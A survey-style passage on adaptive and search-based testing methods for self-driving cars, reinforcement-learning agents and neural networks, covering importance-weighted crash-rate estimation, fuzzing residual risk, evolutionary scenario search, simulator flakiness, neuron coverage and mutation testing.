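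In the basic simulation, the car drove 400 m on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32% of the generated tests, about 20,000 times the rate of 1.58 per 10 million drives in simulated ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from the generated tests agreed with the ordinary-traffic rate within the precision of the experiment, as did the rates for different types of crash. To get a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, the method needed 91,000 tests on average. Random testing needs $(1.645/0.3)^2 / (1.58 \times 10^{-7})$, or about 190 million, which is about 2,100 times as many. For highway drives of up to 25 km, the reduction ranged from 940-fold to 2,300-fold. The same trained network also worked for a second model of car.

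The researchers then drove a real Lincoln with open-source driving software on two test tracks in Michigan, surrounded by simulated vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with 25 million and 21 million tests in ordinary traffic. The widely quoted 100,000-fold acceleration comes from this comparison. It depends on simplified traffic models, which the researchers used because the full models would have required about 10,000 laps, too much work for a university group. The thousandfold figure from the simulations is a better guide to how much the method can speed up testing with realistic traffic.

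Both figures count only the tests used for the estimate, not the simulations that trained the network on 500 processor cores. On the tracks, the car received the positions of simulated vehicles by radio, so the tests could not reveal a failure to detect them. The study varied traffic and road layout but not the weather. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results of random tests in the simulated traffic. This does not establish that the simulated traffic matches traffic on real roads.

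### Correcting the surrogate during testing

A method like this chooses tests partly from what it learned about the cars in training, and a different car may fail in different tests. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, start with a surrogate model trained to predict failures using tests of a different agent, and correct it while testing the agent they want to evaluate. With probability $\varepsilon$ they run a random test. Otherwise they draw random candidates until the surrogate predicts a failure probability above a threshold, usually 0.5, and run that candidate. After every 5,000 tests they retrain the surrogate on the results.

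The weights for this procedure are simple. If a share $c$ of ordinary situations is above the threshold, then

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \begin{cases} 1\,/\,\big(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)/c\big) & \text{above the threshold} \\ 1/\varepsilon & \text{below it} \end{cases}$$

With 20% random tests and 5% of situations above the threshold, a failure the surrogate predicted has a weight of 0.06 and one it didn't predict has a weight of 5. Without random tests, failures below the threshold can never appear, and no weighting can correct for that.

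Yang and colleagues tested the method on three small simulated tasks: a team of agents chasing prey, agents moving to landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged robot walking over rough ground. The table gives the share of the agent's failures that the surrogate recognised before testing and after 150,000 tests, of which different proportions were random.

| Task | Before testing | No random tests | 20% random | 50% random |
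|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing prey | 56% | 10% | 24% | 42% |
| Moving to landmarks | 37% | 40% | 51% | 67% |
| Walking | 41% | 4% | 27% | 45% |

Without random tests, the surrogate for two of the tasks no longer predicted most of the failures it had previously predicted correctly. But its remaining predictions were more accurate. In the chasing task, the share of predicted failures that were actual failures rose from 6% to 35% without random tests, and to 25% with 20% random tests. A tester who counts only the failures found could easily mistake the narrower search, without random tests, for the better one.

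For small test budgets, Yang and colleagues combine three existing surrogates and adjust only how much each contributes, using importance weights to correct the training. After 10,000 tests, this predicted failures better than retraining a single surrogate, scoring 0.54 against 0.21 on the landmark task. The comparison favored the combination because one of its three surrogates had already trained on data from the agent under test. The study measures how well the method finds and predicts failures, but it doesn't use the weights to report a failure rate in use, so it doesn't show how accurate such a rate would be.

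### Active testing of labelled data

Sometimes the system takes little effort to run but the oracle takes a lot. A hospital may have 10,000 scans that a model can classify in minutes, but a radiologist has to examine each scan to judge whether the model was right. In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen and colleagues introduced a method for choosing which items to label. A surrogate predicts where the model is likely to be wrong, the tester labels more of those items, and weights correct the estimate for this uneven sampling.

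Suppose the surrogate classifies 1,000 of the 10,000 scans as doubtful. The radiologist labels 200 of these and 200 of the others, and finds that the model was wrong on 60 of the doubtful scans and 2 of the others. The raw error rate is 15.5%. Each doubtful scan has a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and each other scan has a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The corrected error rate is $(60 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 1.8)/400$, or 3.9%.

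The choice becomes adaptive when the tester refits the surrogate after each label. Each result must then keep the weight it received when its scan was selected, and the weights need a further adjustment because the tester never labels the same scan twice. A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, provided every scan has some chance of selection. It helps to use a different model as the surrogate from the one under test, because a model's own confidence is a bad guide to the errors it makes with high confidence.

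Kossen and colleagues report much more precise estimates of loss and accuracy from fewer labels, and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) continues this work. The scans must still represent the hospital's patients, because the weights correct only for which scans the tester chose to label. The correction also requires known selection probabilities. Testers don't have these when people write questions to defeat one model, so comparing other models on those questions can be unfair.

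### Residual risk in fuzzing

Nobody knows how likely the mutated inputs of a fuzzer such as AFL are to occur in real use, so the tester can't compute importance weights, but may still want to know whether to continue after a week without a crash. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) framework applies a method from ecology to this question. A biologist who keeps catching species that have appeared only once should expect to find more new ones, but has probably found most of them if every catch is a familiar species. STADS treats each input as a catch and each part of the program that it executes as a species.

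The calculation uses the Good–Turing estimator. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. If exactly $n_1$ species have appeared once in $N$ samples, the chance that the next sample contains a new species is approximately $n_1/N$. Suppose a fuzzer has run 100,000 inputs, and 20 branches of the program have each executed on exactly one input. The estimated chance that the next input reaches a new branch is at most 20/100,000, or one in 5,000.

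If no input has caused an error so far, this also limits the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input reveals one. An error would count as a new species, so the chance of finding one can't be greater than the chance of finding anything new. The tester can stop when the estimate falls below some threshold, such as one in a million. The estimate applies only to the fuzzer's next input, and users may send the program quite different data.

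The estimator assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, as in random fuzzing. AFL breaks this assumption, because each input that reaches new code changes which inputs come next. Böhme's early experiments in *STADS* suggested that the estimates were good even for AFL. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially understate the risk for fuzzers like AFL. They attribute this to adaptive bias, meaning that the chance of discovering a particular error rises during the campaign as the fuzzer accumulates better starting points.

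Suppose AFL reaches a rare branch for the first time and then makes thousands of variations of that input, many of which execute the same branch. The branch soon stops counting as a species seen only once, so the estimated risk falls, even though AFL is now closer to whatever lies behind that branch. An engineer who trusts the estimate would stop too early. Böhme and colleagues reported that reaching the intended level of risk might take orders of magnitude longer, and they proposed two classes of estimators that account for the bias.

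The estimate can also be too high, and *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses one reason for this. When one input is the first to call a function containing 30 blocks of code, the usual calculation counts 30 species that have appeared once, although the fuzzer has made only one discovery. Because of the high estimate, the tester continues fuzzing when there is little left to find.

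## Evolving scenarios and images from earlier failures, from 2016

Developers can't learn from a failure rate which conditions cause the failures. From 2016, researchers adapted genetic algorithms to find varied failures and describe those conditions, first for driver-assistance systems and later for networks that process images.

### Searching inside the branches of a decision tree

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested an automatic emergency braking system with the Luxembourg company IEE. The system estimates the time to collision with an object ahead, uses a camera to decide whether the object is a pedestrian, and brakes if necessary. Each test case has one car and one pedestrian. Precipitation, fog, visibility and road shape stay fixed during a run and can be combined in 11,242 ways. Five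 continuous variables describe the car's initial speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and position (two coordinates). A run takes about 1.2 minutes, so trying each combination once would take more than nine days.

A scenario counts as critical if the pedestrian comes within 50 cm of the camera's field of view, the system detects the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty, and the car still hits the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. This oracle leaves out crashes in which the system never detected the pedestrian, although most people would call those failures too.

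The three conditions give three scores in different units. The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that compares scenarios without adding their scores. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as bad on every score and worse on at least one. If the distances are equal, a crash at 50 km/h with 90% certainty dominates a crash at 40 km/h with 80% certainty. If the faster crash had only 60% certainty, neither would dominate, and the algorithm could keep both.

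Ben Abdessalem and colleagues combined this algorithm with a decision tree, which splits data by one condition at a time:

1. Start with 100 varied scenarios that cover as many pairs of weather and road settings as possible.
2. Evolve them for five generations with NSGA-II.
3. Label every scenario run so far as critical or non-critical, and fit a decision tree to the labels.
4. Find the branches that end with more than half of their scenarios critical. Evolve the scenarios in each one for five more generations, without leaving the conditions that define it.
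5. Refit the tree to all the results and return to step 4, until 24 hours have passed.

The search skips a branch once more than 95% of its scenarios are critical, because the tester already knows what happens there. One early tree contained this branch:

| Conditions so far | Scenarios | Share critical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 21% |
| Curved road with a radius of 10 to 40 m | 564 | 41% |
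| Pedestrian's direction below 218.6° | 412 | 51% |
| Pedestrian's speed at least 7.2 km/h | 230 | 69% |

The next generations would therefore contain only curved roads and fairly fast pedestrians. The other 636 scenarios took place on straight roads, ramps or very tight curves, and only 2% of them, about 13, were critical. These 13 may have a different cause, but a search that stays inside the critical branches won't investigate them further.

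The researchers ran the guided search and plain NSGA-II 15 times each, for 24 hours per run. Plain NSGA-II produced 708 distinct scenarios, of which 411 were critical. The guided search produced 1,045, of which 731 were critical, or 78% more. Most of the gain came from the 48% increase in distinct scenarios, while the critical share rose from 58% to 70%. The study did not include random testing, so it shows that the tree improved an evolutionary search but not how much better evolutionary search was than random testing.

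The trees' critical regions also shrank, from 17.2% of the input space to 3.5% on average, and the share of critical scenarios that the trees classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues measured this on the same scenarios they had used to fit the trees, so the figures may overstate how well a tree would predict the results of new tests.

Three senior engineers at IEE, one of whom had worked on the study, discussed the critical regions with the researchers in two two-hour meetings. One region described a car going faster than about 36 km/h around a curve with a radius of 15 to 40 m while a pedestrian crossed slowly. The engineers understood this easily and had expected it, because on a curve the pedestrian enters the camera's view late. They could use it to argue for a camera with a wider field of view or for a warning to slow down on such roads.

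Results that engineers already expected are weak evidence that they learn anything from the method. An unexpected result, that curved roads did not appear as critical in the early trees, was more useful. It led the researchers to find an error in the system's time-to-collision output, which had made them label some collisions as non-critical.

### Predicting scores to save simulations

Two years earlier, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, in *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, had used surrogate models to skip simulations. They tested a system that warns drivers about pedestrians in poor visibility. Three scores guided the search: the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the main warning area, and the shortest time to collision. The surrogates were neural networks that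 predicted each score, with a margin of error that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The search ran a new scenario only if it might rank among the best ten after allowing for that error. This reduced the average number of simulations per generation from ten to 7.9.

In 40 trials of 150 minutes each, the search with surrogates scored significantly better than random testing after the first half hour. Its advantage over the same search without surrogates was not statistically significant, although its worst trial scored much better than the worst trial without them. The 150 minutes exclude the time spent training the surrogate networks on 1,000 simulations of about two minutes each. Those simulations took 33 hours of computing, while a whole search could run only about 75. The networks are worth that effort only if testers reuse them many times.

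Reuse seems possible here. The scores depend on how the car and the pedestrian move, and the system only issues warnings, so the networks should remain valid after the detection software changes. For the same reason, the scores don't measure how close the system came to missing a pedestrian. The search found closer encounters than random testing did, but the comparison doesn't show that it found more missed pedestrians. Some of the scenarios revealed missed or very late detections, and IEE's expert confirmed that manual testing had not covered them.

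Later tools let the scenario change while the car is driving, or choose tests for their novelty. AV-Fuzzer (2020) evolves the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles to reduce the safety margin of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. When it finds a dangerous situation, it searches similar scenarios for worse ones, then restarts from a very different one to find other kinds of failure. AutoFuzz (2021) trains a neural network on earlier results to predict which scenarios will cause a traffic violation unlike those already found. It then changes the scenarios in the direction that increases the predicted likelihood of such a violation.

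### Boundaries between outcomes

Some searches look for the parameter values at which a test's outcome changes. In the cut-in example, a speed difference of 10 m/s leads to a collision at a gap of 19.5 m but not at 20.5 m. A developer learns more from this pair of tests than from a crash at a gap of 5 m, because the pair shows how much margin the controller needs.

Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, searched for the boundaries between performance modes, their term for different kinds of overall result. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal and then a recovery point, while the tester varies only the position of one obstacle. This example has four modes: the vehicle reaches both points, only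 the goal, only the recovery point, or neither.

The search fits a Gaussian process to the scores of the tests already run and uses it to predict where the outcome changes abruptly. It runs a batch of tests there and refits the model. In one illustration, the model located these boundaries only vaguely after 50 tests but fairly sharply after 550. A second step groups the tests by mode and picks out neighbouring tests from different groups. The tester can then see, for example, which small change made the vehicle abandon its mission.

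US naval test facilities used this method, in a tool called RAPT, to find conditions that trigger faults in the safety behaviour of unmanned underwater vehicles. Mullins and his team also turned simulated boundaries into field tests on a real vehicle. Currents and small errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position can make it decide to return home earlier or later, so the same scenario may end in different modes on different runs. Underwater, a boundary is therefore usually a band in which both outcomes occur, and a single pair of runs can't locate it.

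DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella published in 2020, extended the idea to image classifiers and lane-keeping systems. It evolves pairs of inputs instead of single ones, looking for two very similar inputs, such as two drawings of a 5, where the system handles one correctly and the other wrongly. The search also rewards pairs unlike those it has already found. Failures only on badly distorted digits are a good sign, because the boundary between the classifier's correct and wrong answers then lies far from ordinary handwriting. It is a cause for concern if a slight change to a neat digit makes the classifier fail.

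New tests can also start from a test that the system passed. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) observes that most generators discard scenarios in which the car drives well, although the same surroundings may contain difficult situations that the car never entered. Its method keeps the track and changes the car's position, speed and direction until the car begins to misbehave.

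Calò and colleagues (2020) changed the driving system instead of the scenario. Their first search finds a collision, and a second one looks for different settings for the system that would have avoided it. If the second search finds any, the collision was avoidable, but even if it finds none, a different design might still have avoided the collision.

### Filling a map of features

A genetic algorithm keeps the tests with the best scores, which may all be alike. MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015, keeps the best test of each kind. DeepHyperion (2021) applied it to the testing of neural networks. For a lane-keeping system, it works roughly like this:

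1. The tester chooses two features that a person can understand, such as the number of bends and the radius of the tightest bend. Dividing each into ten ranges gives a map of 100 cells.
2. The tester runs some initial roads, scores each by how far the car strayed from the middle of its lane, and puts each road into the cell that matches its features. If two roads belong in the same cell, only the one with the worse driving stays.
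3. The algorithm picks a road from the map, changes it slightly and runs the new road.
4. It works out which cell the new road belongs in. The road goes in if the cell is empty or if the car strayed further than on the road already there.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the cell for three bends and a tightest radius of 40 to 50 m contains a road on which the car strayed 0.8 m. The algorithm tightens one bend to 35 m, and the car strays only 0.6 m. An ordinary genetic algorithm would probably discard this road because its score is lower. MAP-Elites compares it only with the road in the cell for 30 to 40 m, and keeps it if that cell is empty. It can then change the new road to produce others with even tighter bends, where the driving may be much worse.

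The finished map shows the combinations of features for which the search found failures. Each cell contains only the worst road found, so a cell with one failure among 50 roads looks the same as a cell where every road failed. An empty cell may represent an impossible combination or one that the search never reached. The number of cells also grows quickly as features are added. Three features with ten ranges each give 1,000 cells, so 1,200 runs average barely more than one per cell. A person chooses the features in advance, so the map won't reveal whether failures depend on something else, such as the colour of the road surface.

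### Grouping failed images

HUDD (2021) looks for the features after testing. For each image that a neural network got wrong, it computes how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer. It then groups images in which the same neurons mattered. An engineer looks for what the images in each group have in common. In a network that detects where a driver is looking, one group might consist of faces turned far to the side and another of half-closed eyes. HUDD can use each group to pick similar images from an unlabelled collection, so that people can label them for retraining.

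The engineer may see a pattern that isn't there, particularly in a small group. SEDE (2022) replaces this visual judgement with a rule that testers can check. Its simulator draws faces from settings such as head angle and light direction. A genetic algorithm searches for settings that produce images similar to those in a group, including some that the network gets right. A second program compares the images that the network gets right with those it gets wrong and derives a rule that separates them, such as "head turned more than 40 degrees". SEDE then generates new images that satisfy the rule.

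If the network also fails on most of the new images, the rule probably describes the failure well within the simulator, but it may not hold for real photographs. For example, the real failures might come from reflections on glasses, which the simulator can't draw. SEDE would then have to describe the group using the settings the simulator has, and the resulting rule could give the wrong cause.

### Reinforcement learning against random testing

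All these methods rest on the assumption that guidance from earlier results is worth the extra effort. The best way to check this is to compare a guided search with a random generator, using the same budget and oracle for both. A replication study made this comparison for MORLOT, a test generator based on reinforcement learning, and got a very different result from the original study.

Haq, Shin and Briand introduced MORLOT in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022). It tests a self-driving car in the CARLA simulator by changing the surroundings during the drive. At each step it chooses among 17 small changes, such as steering the car in front slightly to the left, speeding up a pedestrian or thickening the fog. Its goal is to make the car violate six requirements, including staying in the lane, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules.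 In the original study, MORLOT found significantly more violations than random search and other leading methods.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random search and found that the two methods' code counted collisions differently. CARLA's sensors often registered a collision while the computed distance between the two objects was still slightly above zero. MORLOT's code counted these collisions, but the random generator's code, in its default setting, used only the distance and missed most of them. The researchers therefore ran random testing with both ways of counting, using 20 four-hour trials per method on each route. The table gives the average number of violations per trial.

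| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The distance-only results matched those in the original study. When both methods used the sensors, Giamattei and colleagues found no significant difference in how many of the six requirements each method violated or how quickly it did so.

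They also worked out why MORLOT had learned so little. It stores what it learns in a table with one row for each situation, and it describes each situation with 19 mostly continuous numbers. Almost every situation was therefore new, so MORLOT could not use what it had learned in earlier ones. It also chose its actions to suit whichever unviolated requirement currently gave the highest reward. After violating the easy requirements, it often spent the rest of its budget on the one about hitting fixed objects such as traffic signs, which neither method violated in any trial.

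Giamattei and colleagues then improved the learner by replacing its table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, and giving it a single goal, a collision with the car in front. On the straight and right-turn routes, it caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. The four hours included training, so the comparison is fairer than ones that count only the tests run after training.

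On the left turn, the same learner did significantly worse than random testing. Its reward rose as the two cars got closer, so it learned to steer the front car towards the car under test, which rarely led to a collision on that route. The random generator's steering commands mostly cancelled out, so the front car went straight on into an obstacle at the start of the bend. It stopped there, partly blocking the lane, and the car under test drove into it.

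The collisions on all three routes happened because the front car had stopped partly in the lane. The method that found twice as many collisions had therefore found more examples of the same weakness, which a developer could have learned about from the first one. Counting failure modes instead of collisions would have shown little difference between the two methods.

Competitions between test generators at the SBFT workshop on search-based and fuzz testing avoid some of these problems by giving all entrants the same system and budget. But if the entrants all use the same simulator, the winner may be the tool best at finding that simulator's faults.

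### One road, three simulators

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran one lane-keeping system in three simulators on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. A failure that comes from the simulator can misdirect an adaptive search, as an oracle's false alarms can, because the search will generate more tests from that failure.

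The MultiSim method runs every test in two simulators. It searches for roads on which the car drives badly in both, favoring those where the two scores are close. The researchers counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in the remaining simulator. In tests of three lane-keeping systems, an average of 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for two separate searches whose results were merged at the end and 47% for a search in one simulator.

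Agreement between simulators is only indirect evidence of what would happen on a real road. If all three simplify tyre grip in the same way, they can all show a failure that would never happen, or all miss one that would. A search that favours agreement will also neglect a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces. *SimFusion* (2026) instead combines rough and detailed simulators in one search, and its evaluation reruns every failure from the rough simulator in the detailed one before counting it.

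Even a single simulator may give different results for the same test. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA to be potentially flaky, meaning that they could pass on one run and fail on the next. They attributed this to unintended randomness in the simulator, for example from bugs and the software that draws the images. With another set-up, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. The researchers discarded those tests.

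Suppose a population contains 100 scenarios, each with a 1 in 20 chance of ending in a collision on each run because of a timing quirk in the simulator. About five of them will collide on the first run. A genetic algorithm will then breed from these five, although they are no more dangerous than the other 95. If the tester runs each of the five another four times, each has an 81% chance of not colliding again. These 20 extra runs prevent most of the wasted breeding.

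Testers should not discard every flaky failure, however, because the randomness may come from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a mobile robot whose simulated runs vary partly because its neural network's response time varies and messages between its programs arrive late. Real robots have such delays too. If a robot hits an obstacle in one run out of 20, the developer needs to know, so testers should record how often each scenario fails and look for the cause before blaming the simulator.

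## Coverage of a neural network as feedback, from 2017

Code coverage, which guides fuzzers such as American Fuzzy Lop, is poor feedback for a neural network because almost every input runs the same code. The network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, which are learned in training rather than written by a programmer. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reported that, for each of 15 networks, ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code.

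### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines the outputs of earlier units into one number and passes it on. A test activates a neuron if that number exceeds a threshold $t$. The neuron coverage of a set of tests $T$ is the share of the network's neurons $N$ that at least one test activates:

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\big|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}\big|}{|N|}$$

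Suppose a driving network has four neurons and the threshold is 0.5. Three invented tests give these outputs:

| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend in sunshine | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Same bend, slightly darker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Bend in fog | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 75% |

The darker image activates no new neuron, so a fuzzer would not use it as a starting point for further tests, even though it could be the most important of the three. Pei and colleagues found a real pair of this kind, in which a driving network correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. If the threshold were 0.25, the darker image would activate neuron 4 and the fuzzer would keep it.

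With a threshold of 0.75, the ten random inputs that executed all the code activated at most about a third of the neurons in any network, and under 2% in the three that classified photographs. Pei and colleagues also compared pairs of handwritten digits in a network with 268 neurons, of which each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. They took this as evidence that neuron coverage reflects how many of the network's learned rules the tests have used. But it might also mean that coverage depends mainly on which digits are in the test set, which a tester can check without looking inside the network.

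### Making networks disagree

DeepXplore generates tests for several networks that do the same job, and treats a disagreement between them as a probable error. It starts from a seed image that all the networks put in the same class $c$, and picks one network, $F_j$, at random. It then changes the image to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence that image $x$ belongs to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The first two terms push the chosen network away from the others, and the third pushes the image towards new coverage. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance.

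Suppose three networks are 80%, 90% and 85% confident that an image shows a car, and DeepXplore picks the third. The inactive neuron's output is 0.2. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the values Pei and colleagues used for images, the total is 0.87. For a darker version of the image, the confidences are 78%, 88% and 40% and the neuron's output is 0.6, so the total rises to 1.32. The neuron accounts for 0.04 of this 0.45 increase.

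DeepXplore finds such changes by gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, adjusts the image in the direction that increases it, and repeats until the networks disagree. Training uses almost the same calculation but adjusts the weights instead of the image. To keep the tests valid, the user restricts the permitted changes. One restriction allows DeepXplore only to brighten or darken the whole image, and another allows it only to add small black patches, like dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but can't delete any, so that the app keeps working.

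The 15 networks came from five datasets: handwritten digits, photographs, road images, PDF files and Android apps. From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements, at an average of about one a second on a laptop. Disagreements were therefore easy to find, but these results don't show whether coverage helped. Pei and colleagues tested that separately on digits, in three trials with and without the coverage term. The term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by about 12%. They argued that it was still worth having because it made the tests more diverse. However, they measured diversity by how far each test's pixels differed from its seed, which also rises when the images are more distorted.

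Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore's tests as training data. They added 100 of them to the 60,000 training images for each of three digit networks, labelled them by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images (images with small changes chosen to fool a network). The often-quoted gain of "up to 3%" comes from this comparison, not from a comparison with the original networks, which already classified more than 98% of ordinary test digits correctly and so could improve by less than two percentage points. The experiment covered three of the 15 networks, all three small.

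A majority vote can also be wrong, and DeepXplore can't detect an error that all the networks make. It also has trouble finding disagreements between near-identical networks, and found none within 1,000 steps when two networks' training sets differed by a single image.

### A fuzzing loop for images

Two tools from 2019 adapted the fuzzer's queue to neural networks and needed only one network to test. Xie, Ma and colleagues describe the first in *DeepHunter*. It works roughly as follows:

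1. Put images that the network classifies correctly into a queue.
2. Pick an image, favouring those that the fuzzer has used less often.
3. Change it at random, for example by rotating it, shifting it, blurring it or altering its contrast.
4. Check that the result is probably still valid. An image may go through only one geometric change, such as a rotation, because several in a row could turn a 6 into a 9. If a change affects many pixels, each may change only slightly.
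5. Run the network. If it now gives a different answer, save the image as a failure.
6. Otherwise, put the image into the queue if it increases coverage, and discard it if it doesn't.
7. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Simple neuron coverage can be too easy to satisfy for this purpose. The ordinary test set for one group of PDF malware detectors already activated all their neurons, so a fuzzer would have discarded every new file at step 6. DeepHunter can use finer measures. One of them divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections. If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 2 and there are ten sections, an output of 1.3 counts as new coverage unless an earlier test produced one between 1.2 and 1.4. Xie and colleagues reported that up to 98% of the changed images were valid.

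*TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019) records the outputs of a chosen layer for each input and keeps the input if those outputs are more than a set distance from all earlier ones. It was tested on failures that can be detected without labelled answers. In one experiment, the fuzzer searched for inputs that made a digit classifier with unsafe arithmetic produce an invalid number. It found one in each of ten runs, while random search found none. In another, a classifier's numbers were reduced from 32 bits to 16. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 ordinary test images, but for 70% of its starting images the fuzzer found a similar image on which they disagreed. These are good results for coverage guidance, although both concern faulty arithmetic rather than what a network has failed to learn.

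### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

By the time these tools appeared, other researchers were questioning the measure itself. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial images almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage measures create, while natural images occupied very little of it. A tool that searches for adversarial images will therefore find plenty, whichever parts of the space it covers. They argued that earlier studies had credited coverage with failures that the adversarial search had produced. For natural images, they found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of images the network got wrong. The paper was short and its experiments preliminary, but its explanation fits DeepXplore's results, where the search found more disagreements without the coverage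 term.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, a much larger study from the same year by Dong, Zhang and colleagues, compared 25 measures of coverage, robustness, attack and defence across 100 networks. Robustness here means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. The study found little correlation between coverage and robustness, and retraining to improve coverage did not make networks more robust. Tests could still be good at finding failures without helping to fix them, so this result is stronger evidence against using coverage as a goal for retraining than against using it to guide a search.

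Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) directly tested neuron coverage as a guide for generating tests in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to existing attack algorithms that rewarded higher neuron coverage, then compared the resulting tests by how many defects they found, how natural the images looked, and whether the network's wrong answers were spread over many classes or concentrated in a few. Higher coverage made the tests worse on all three measures, probably because the easiest way to activate an unused neuron is often to make the image look strange.

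*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) replaces neuron coverage with a measure of how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. In the four-neuron example, neurons 1 and 3 are both active in the first two tests and both inactive in the third. An image that activated neuron 1 without neuron 3 would add nothing to neuron coverage, but the layer-wise measure would register the new combination. Yuan and colleagues found that their measure correlated with the diversity of a test set for both images and text, and that a fuzzer guided by it found more varied errors. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) found that invalid images can inflate coverage, so their method filters out images that are too unlike the training data.

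These measures answer part of the criticism, since a tester who wants varied tests has some reason to use them, but varied tests don't necessarily find failures that matter in use. In early 2026, coverage was still one of the most common forms of guidance in research on fuzzing AI systems, although higher coverage doesn't reliably mean that the tests find more faults.

### Planting faults in the network

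Mutation testing measures whether tests would detect a fault, rather than how much of a network they activate. The tester plants faults in the system on purpose, whereas the fuzzers above mutate its inputs. For a neural network, a planted fault may be a wrong training setting, mislabelled data or missing data. The tester trains a faulty copy, called a mutant, and checks whether the tests show that it performs worse than the original. Training involves chance, so the tester trains each version about 20 times and looks for a statistically significant difference.

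*DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) uses the mutants that a test set fails to detect as feedback, and looks for new images that would detect them. It also gives an example of how to score a test set. Suppose the training images can expose any mutant that has lost at least 10% of its training data, while the test set can expose only mutants that have lost at least 25%. At most 99% of the data can be removed, so the detectable range runs from 10% to 99%. The test set covers the part from 25% to 99%, which is $0.74/0.89$, or 83%, of that range.

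DeepMetis uses a genetic algorithm with two scores. One favours images that the mutant gets wrong or almost wrong, and the other favours images unlike those already found. An image counts as a solution if the original network classifies it correctly and a mutant does not. In most experiments the search added up the first score over five separately trained copies of the mutant, because a single copy may misclassify an image only by chance. For handwritten digits, DeepMetis moves points on the curves that make up the digit, which is more likely to keep the digit readable than changing individual pixels.

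Riccio and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognizes digits and one that estimates where an eye is looking. The generated images raised the test sets' ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. In a second experiment, they left out one mutant at a time, generated tests for the others, and found that these tests detected the missing mutant 82% of the time. The second result is better evidence, because developers want tests that detect faults nobody has thought of.

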